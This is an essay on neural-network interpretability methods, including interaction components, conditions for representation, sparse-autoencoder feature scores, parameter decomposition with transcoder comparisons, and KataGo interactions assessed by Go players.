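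Recurrence also can't establish whether AND and OR terms are the right vocabulary. Two networks with the same masked scores have the same components in any vocabulary, including parity terms. When two networks share only some of their rules, the wrong vocabulary can even do better on this check. For example, two networks might both add 1 to the score when A and B are visible, while the first also adds 1 when B and C are visible and the second adds 1 when A and C are.

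| Vocabulary | Terms in the first network | Terms in the second network | Shared, with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AB, BC | AB, AC | 1 of 2 |
| Parity (leaving out the constant) | A, B, C, AB, BC | A, B, C, AB, AC | 4 of 5 |

The AND terms correctly show that the networks share one of their two rules. The parity terms split each rule into smaller pieces, most of which are the same across the networks.

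Recurrence establishes a fact about behaviour. If an interaction keeps its sign across new inputs and separately trained networks much more often than a baseline matched for order, then networks trained for that task respond consistently to the combination of input parts involved, at least under that kind of masking. This makes the interaction useful for prediction, unlike a list of interactions made for a single input.

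The existing tests check only whether an interaction is salient and which sign it has, so they use little of this predictive power. A stronger test would average each interaction's effect over half of the faces and use the averages to predict all 512 masked scores of every remaining face. If these predictions were clearly more accurate than predictions from single parts alone, that would show that the joint effects help predict scores for faces the analyst had not used to find them.

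## Checking that the network uses a component, and what the component means

A component can recur across inputs and networks even if those networks don't use it to reach their answers. Evidence that a network uses a component has to come from inside the network, and it helps to decide beforehand what would count as evidence. Philosophers of cognitive science face a similar problem when they ask whether a brain state represents something or merely accompanies it.

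### Three conditions on a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from that literature and turns each into an experiment:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property.

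An analyst can test whether a network's activations contain information about a property by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and checking it on new inputs. To test whether the network uses that information, the analyst edits the activations so that predictions of the property become less certain while predictions of other properties hardly change. If the network uses the information, its performance should then fall in the way that losing the information would predict. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it relies on information that the subject is singular, erasing that information should bring the two closer to 50% each. If the edit instead produces "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, performance also falls, but the model still treats the subject as singular, so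 the edit must have damaged something else.

Testing for misrepresentation requires a case where the network makes a mistake. Harding imagines that the language model BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The analyst edits the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the misrepresentation caused the rejection, BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence.

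Harding regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, because this makes the resulting claims less general. The second objection is a useful warning when judging claims about a network, since an experiment on verb agreement can show that the network uses a component for that task, but "the network knows which nouns are singular" is a much broader claim.

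### Interactions and features under the three conditions

| Condition | The interaction of "green" and "hand" | A feature labelled "verb" |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Its size may vary with the meaning of the phrase, but it combines several runs of the network and is not a state in any of them | The analyst can check whether its activity predicts verbs in new text |
| Use | The network has no access to it, though some internal state that detects the phrase may have a role | The analyst can remove it and see whether the model gets worse at tasks that depend on verbs |
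| Misrepresentation | The term is active whenever both words are visible, so it cannot misfire | It may be active on the noun "waltzes" |

The analyst computes the interaction by comparing the network's single run on the whole sentence "he is a green hand" with other runs in which words are missing. The result describes how the network would respond to various inputs, and it doesn't exist anywhere in the network while the network is processing the sentence. Calling it encoded knowledge in the sense used here requires the further hypothesis that some internal state detects the phrase and pushes the output towards "beginner". The interaction is a good reason to look for such a state, but it doesn't show that the state exists.

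Features can meet all three conditions, but the last one is easy to misjudge. If a "verb" feature is active on "waltzes", either the network has made a mistake or the analyst has mislabelled the feature. Switching the feature off helps to tell which. If the network's answer improves, the network had probably misclassified the word. If the answer stays the same or gets worse, the label is more likely to be wrong.

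Carrying information is not enough to make a component encoded knowledge, because artefacts carry information too. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, treats artefacts as a third category alongside signal and noise. A lens flare shows where the light was, although nothing in the scene had that shape. Buckner used to get a migraine aura, a jagged pattern across the field of vision, when cycling through one German forest where sunlight flickered between the trees. At that time the aura perfectly predicted being in the forest, but the pattern was not part of the forest.

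Another of Buckner's examples comes from decomposing a signal into pure tones. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1, a sum of tones that approximates it always overshoots near the jump, reaching about 1.18 or more. Adding more tones moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't remove it. The overshoot is produced by the approximation, since the signal itself never goes above 1, but it is still an excellent guide to where the jump is.

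Buckner asks whether the features that networks detect belong to the world, while the question here is whether the components that analysts find belong to the network. One of the proposed tests, changing something and observing the effects, applies to both questions. Buckner allows that this test may be too strict for some sciences, but that is a weak reason to skip it in interpretability, where researchers can change any activation or weight.

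### What observing activations leaves open

Researchers usually find features by observing when they are active, then assume that editing them will have the corresponding effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that this assumption can fail. By their Proposition 1, we can learn from activations and outputs how the output changes only in directions in which the activations vary. For an edit in any other direction, the observations are compatible with any effect, including none, unless we know more about how the network responds.

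Take activations with just two numbers, a and b. In every sentence we observe, a varies but b is 1.

| Activations (a, b) | Network with output 2a | Network with output 2a + 5(b − 1) | Network with output 2a − 5(b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), observed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1), observed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 1), observed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (2, 2), after an edit to b | 4 | 9 | −1 |

Any correlation, significance test or probe that uses only the observed rows gives the same result for all three networks. But raising b by 1 leaves the output of one network unchanged, increases another's by 5 and decreases the third's by 5.

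The same thing happens when b varies but always equals a, as with two features that always occur together. Outputs of 2a, 2b and a + b then agree on every observation, but raising a alone by 1 changes them by 2, 0 and 1. Collecting more sentences of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the three formulas.

Guo and colleagues grouped their prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven prompts in a group. The activations in a group could therefore vary in at most ten directions, and almost all of a typical edit lay outside those directions. A larger and more varied sample would cover more directions, so the proposition is less damaging to a study of millions of texts than to a study of a few prompts.

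However, unlimited data would not make association a reliable guide to the effect of an edit. Guo and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gap between the change that a linear probe predicts and the first-order effect of the edit, which is the effect one would calculate from the network's local sensitivity. The gap has three sources:

- The slope across different prompts can differ from the network's sensitivity on any one of them.
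- In natural text, other features rise and fall with the one of interest, whereas an edit moves that one alone.
- The size of an edit and the network's sensitivity to it can vary together from prompt to prompt, as when removing a feature that is rarely active.

In practice, a feature's statistical association with an output can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. The language model Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature with the strongest statistical association barely changed this probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so their averages are better evidence. Across four pairs of language models and autoencoders, probes predicted the right direction of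 change in only 17–35% of the cases where removing a single feature changed the output. These figures are below one half probably in part because the probes read only the last word position, so they predict no change for a feature that is inactive there.

Predictions from gradients had the right sign in 91–97% of cases. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each activation, and one backward pass computes it for a given prompt. A record of the activations alone doesn't contain this information. The gradient describes sensitivity only near the current activations, so its predictions become less reliable as edits get bigger.

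A feature's description score, however high, can't establish that the network uses the feature either. Interactions provide better evidence in one respect, because masking words shows how they affect the output. But masking intervenes on the input, and two networks with identical masked scores can respond quite differently when someone edits the same activation in both.

Editing can also give misleading results. Autoencoders with largely random directions can score well on causal editing, which is why Harding's requirement that an edit leave other properties unchanged matters. Removing components can also fail to show that the network uses them. If one component adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing.

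### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq and colleagues have made the strongest attempt so far to connect components to how a network computes. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece has a direction it reads and a direction it writes. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with the read direction, then adds that multiple of the write direction to the output. For example, if a piece reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 1), the activations (3, 5) give 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3). A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

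The pieces have to meet four requirements:

- **Faithfulness to the weights:** they add up to the network's real weights. A leftover matrix absorbs any difference, and training keeps it small.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- **Faithfulness to the mechanism:** every set of pieces that includes the needed ones produces the same output.
- **Simplicity:** each piece contains as little machinery as possible. A penalty on pieces that the network needs very often discourages one piece from doing several unrelated jobs.

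A second network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). Training then weakens each piece to somewhere between its rating and full strength, and penalises any change in the output. A piece rated 0.3, for example, keeps between 30% and 100% of its strength. An earlier version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), weakened the pieces by random amounts and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. The newer version also searches step by step for the amounts that change the output most.

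It may seem excessive to demand that unneeded pieces be removable in every combination, when removing all of them at once would be easier to check. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 2, so it doubles its input. Someone proposes a piece of 2 for the first training example, another piece of 2 for the second, and a leftover of −2 that no example needs. These add up to 2, as they should. Now run the layer on the first example:

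| Pieces kept | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The first example's piece | 2 | correct |
| The pieces for both examples | 4 | twice too large |
| The first example's piece and the leftover | 0 | zero |
| All three | 2 | correct |

Bushnaq and colleagues constructed a giant lookup table as a warning. This decomposition merely memorises examples, but it would pass the easier check because removing all the unneeded pieces together works. It fails the stricter requirement, because removing one unneeded piece while keeping the other doesn't work. The stricter requirement also lets explanations be combined, because the pieces needed for one input don't interfere with another. When two pieces cancel each other, the stricter requirement counts both as needed.

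### How the pieces performed

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to all 24 weight matrices in the layers of their 67-million-parameter language model, but not to the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces ended up with a role, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

| What the model runs on | Loss (lower is better) | Share of the original training compute that gives the same loss |
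|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

When the model uses only the needed pieces, 2% of the total, the typical probability it gives the correct next token is about a fifth lower than the original model's. That is impressive for so few pieces, but the loss is no better than the original model's was an eighth of the way through training. Adding back random amounts of the supposedly unneeded pieces improves the predictions, so those pieces must contribute something.

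Searching for harmful combinations gave worse results. After 20 steps, the tokens that the original model favoured kept a geometric average of about 44% of their probability. They kept 2% after 80 steps and almost none after 160. The model therefore meets the requirement in most combinations but not in the worst ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, since a thorough search can add up tiny disturbances from parts of the network that hardly matter, but they say they don't yet know how much robustness is enough. The results with random amounts rule out a crude lookup table, which would fail almost immediately, but they don't rule out subtler errors.

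### Transcoders, new random starts and edits

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders, small networks that imitate a layer of the original with a few active features at a time. With each method's normal training, the weight pieces predicted text better than the transcoders for the same number of active components. That comparison favoured the weight pieces, because their training targeted the model's final output while the transcoders' training targeted each layer separately. When the training for every method targeted the final output, the weight pieces no longer did better.

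A different result from the same experiments is more revealing. The researchers replaced four layers at once and gave each transcoder either the original activations or activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements. The table shows how much the loss rose:

| Method | Tested under its training conditions | Tested under the other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
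| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Weight pieces | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A transcoder that really reproduced its layer would work in both conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained on activations with errors had learned to compensate for one another's errors. So although these transcoders fitted the output well, at least some of what their features do is an artefact of how they were trained.

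The weight pieces also don't seem to split into narrower versions when more are available. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the standard number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the components available. A second test is less convincing. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, against 57% for a pair of transcoders. But few pieces had close matches across runs at all, which would keep this figure low even if pieces did split.

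The method's weakest result is how poorly its pieces match across runs. The researchers repeated the decomposition from a new random start and paired each direction with the most similar one in the other run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that pieces write and 0.52 for those they read. For whole pieces, which match only if both directions do, it was 0.28. Transcoders trained in the normal way reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful sets of mechanisms. If they are right, a piece could describe a real mechanism without belonging to a unique list of the network's knowledge. Their results also show that the more reproducible method need not be the more faithful one, since transcoders were not designed to follow the network's own weights.

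The best evidence of use comes from removing pieces. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model gives the lost probability to other closing marks, such as ")". This is what Harding means by getting worse in the expected way, because the model still predicts a closing mark but is less able to pick the right one. The evidence for the full explanation is much less clear. A set of only 14 pieces predicted ">" correctly on its own, but failed completely when the search chose how much of the other pieces to add back.

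Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a component that was active on the first character of emoticons and rewrote its output direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model would complete ":" as the surprised face ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. A conventional small add-on, trained on 947 examples, made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers say they chose a favourable case. The edit confirms that the component responds to emoticon contexts. It is weaker evidence that the network had used the component to choose emoticons, because making any reliable emoticon detector strongly favour "o" should have a similar effect.

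Calling the pieces a network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models, a philosophical assumption that Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They take it for granted that networks have parts that do different things on different inputs. The small number of pieces needed fits this assumption, but the training procedure rewards small numbers. The accuracy that remains is better evidence, and it is good but not close to complete.

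### Whether a component needs a location

Interactions have no specific location in the network, whereas a weight piece has an exact place and a feature has a direction at a known layer. A critic can object that this makes it impossible to test whether the network uses interactions.

Part of the answer is that a real function can be spread across several parts of a network. Researchers have often studied attention heads, the units that move information between word positions, one at a time. In the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues traced the heads' attention to recent words back to a pair of weight pieces that extend across several heads. When they removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent words collapsed in every head that had attended strongly to them. Examining only one head would have missed part of this function.

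But something can be spread out and still have a location. The pair of pieces is a definite set of numbers that researchers can subtract, whereas Zhang and colleagues don't identify such a set for any interaction. Interactions recur across inputs and models, which supports the claim that they describe stable behaviour, but a system needn't use every stable property it has. For example, a car's top speed depends on the entire car, but the car doesn't use its top speed to move.

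An experiment could still link interactions to the network's internal workings. Researchers could retrain a model slightly so that the interaction of "green" and "hand" disappears from some sentences while the other interactions stay the same. Success on those sentences alone would be weak evidence, because a model with millions of weights can fit a few thousand scores in many ways. If the interaction also vanished from new sentences, and the model no longer understood the idiom, there would be a much stronger case that the interaction corresponds to something real inside the model. Zhang and colleagues hope for "communicative learning", in which people inspect and adjust a network's patterns directly. If that worked, it would provide this kind of evidence.

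### Asking Go players what the interactions mean

Even a component that the network uses may mean nothing to a person. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) asked professional Go players whether such components meant anything to them. The paper studies the part of the program KataGo that estimates which side is winning. For each board, the researchers chose five white and five black stones as the input parts and left the other stones in place. Go suits masking unusually well because removing a stone leaves an empty point, which is normal on a board.

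The boards as a whole were less normal. Removing stones at random can leave five white stones and no black ones among the ten, and such imbalances were rare in KataGo's training. KataGo's scores flattened out on these boards, which produced mostly high-order interactions that were hard to read. Zhou and colleagues therefore subtracted an adjustable correction for each level of imbalance, which weakened the high-order interactions. The correction is sensible, but it means the patterns the players saw depended partly on a decision to make them simpler.

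Each board still needed 100 to 250 interactions, too many to teach anyone. The researchers looked instead for coalitions, groups of stones that appear together in several interactions, and gave each coalition a share of the effect of every interaction that contains it. A coalition of three stones receives three-fifths of the effect of a five-stone interaction, three-quarters of the effect of a four-stone interaction, and the full effect of the interaction between its own three stones. If, for example, those effects were 1.0, −0.4 and 0.6, the coalition's total would be 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 in White's favour. Guided by the players, the researchers marked 50 coalitions.

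Some of the results made sense to the players, but others baffled them. In one game, adding a certain white stone to a group lowered the group's value, and the players agreed that the stone contributed little. In another game, stones 6, 7 and 8 together were worth 1.00 to White, while stones 3, 6 and 7 were worth 1.15 to Black, and the players could not see why.

The surprising shapes could be new insights into the game, as Zhou and colleagues present them, but KataGo could also have misjudged the position, or the shapes could be artefacts of the masking and the corrections. The agreements are also fairly weak evidence, because the players were co-authors who interpreted values they had already seen. Many of the comparisons were only about which of two coalitions was worth more, so random guesses would agree with a player half the time.

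Researchers who study interactions do not promise that people will recognise them. Li and Zhang call the concepts they found only "partially aligned with human intuition", and Zhang and colleagues compare interactions in text to phrases that a network has learned, which may not be the phrases a person would pick. Buckner makes a good case that patterns can be real even if people cannot see them. For example, some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see markings in plumage that looks plain to us.

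If a familiar shape confirms the method and an unfamiliar one is a discovery, nothing the players say could count against the components. If the players ranked the coalitions before seeing the values, their agreement with those values would be informative. For shapes that baffle the players, the researchers could set up the same stones on new boards and have KataGo play the positions out with its full search, to see whether the side the coalition favours does better.
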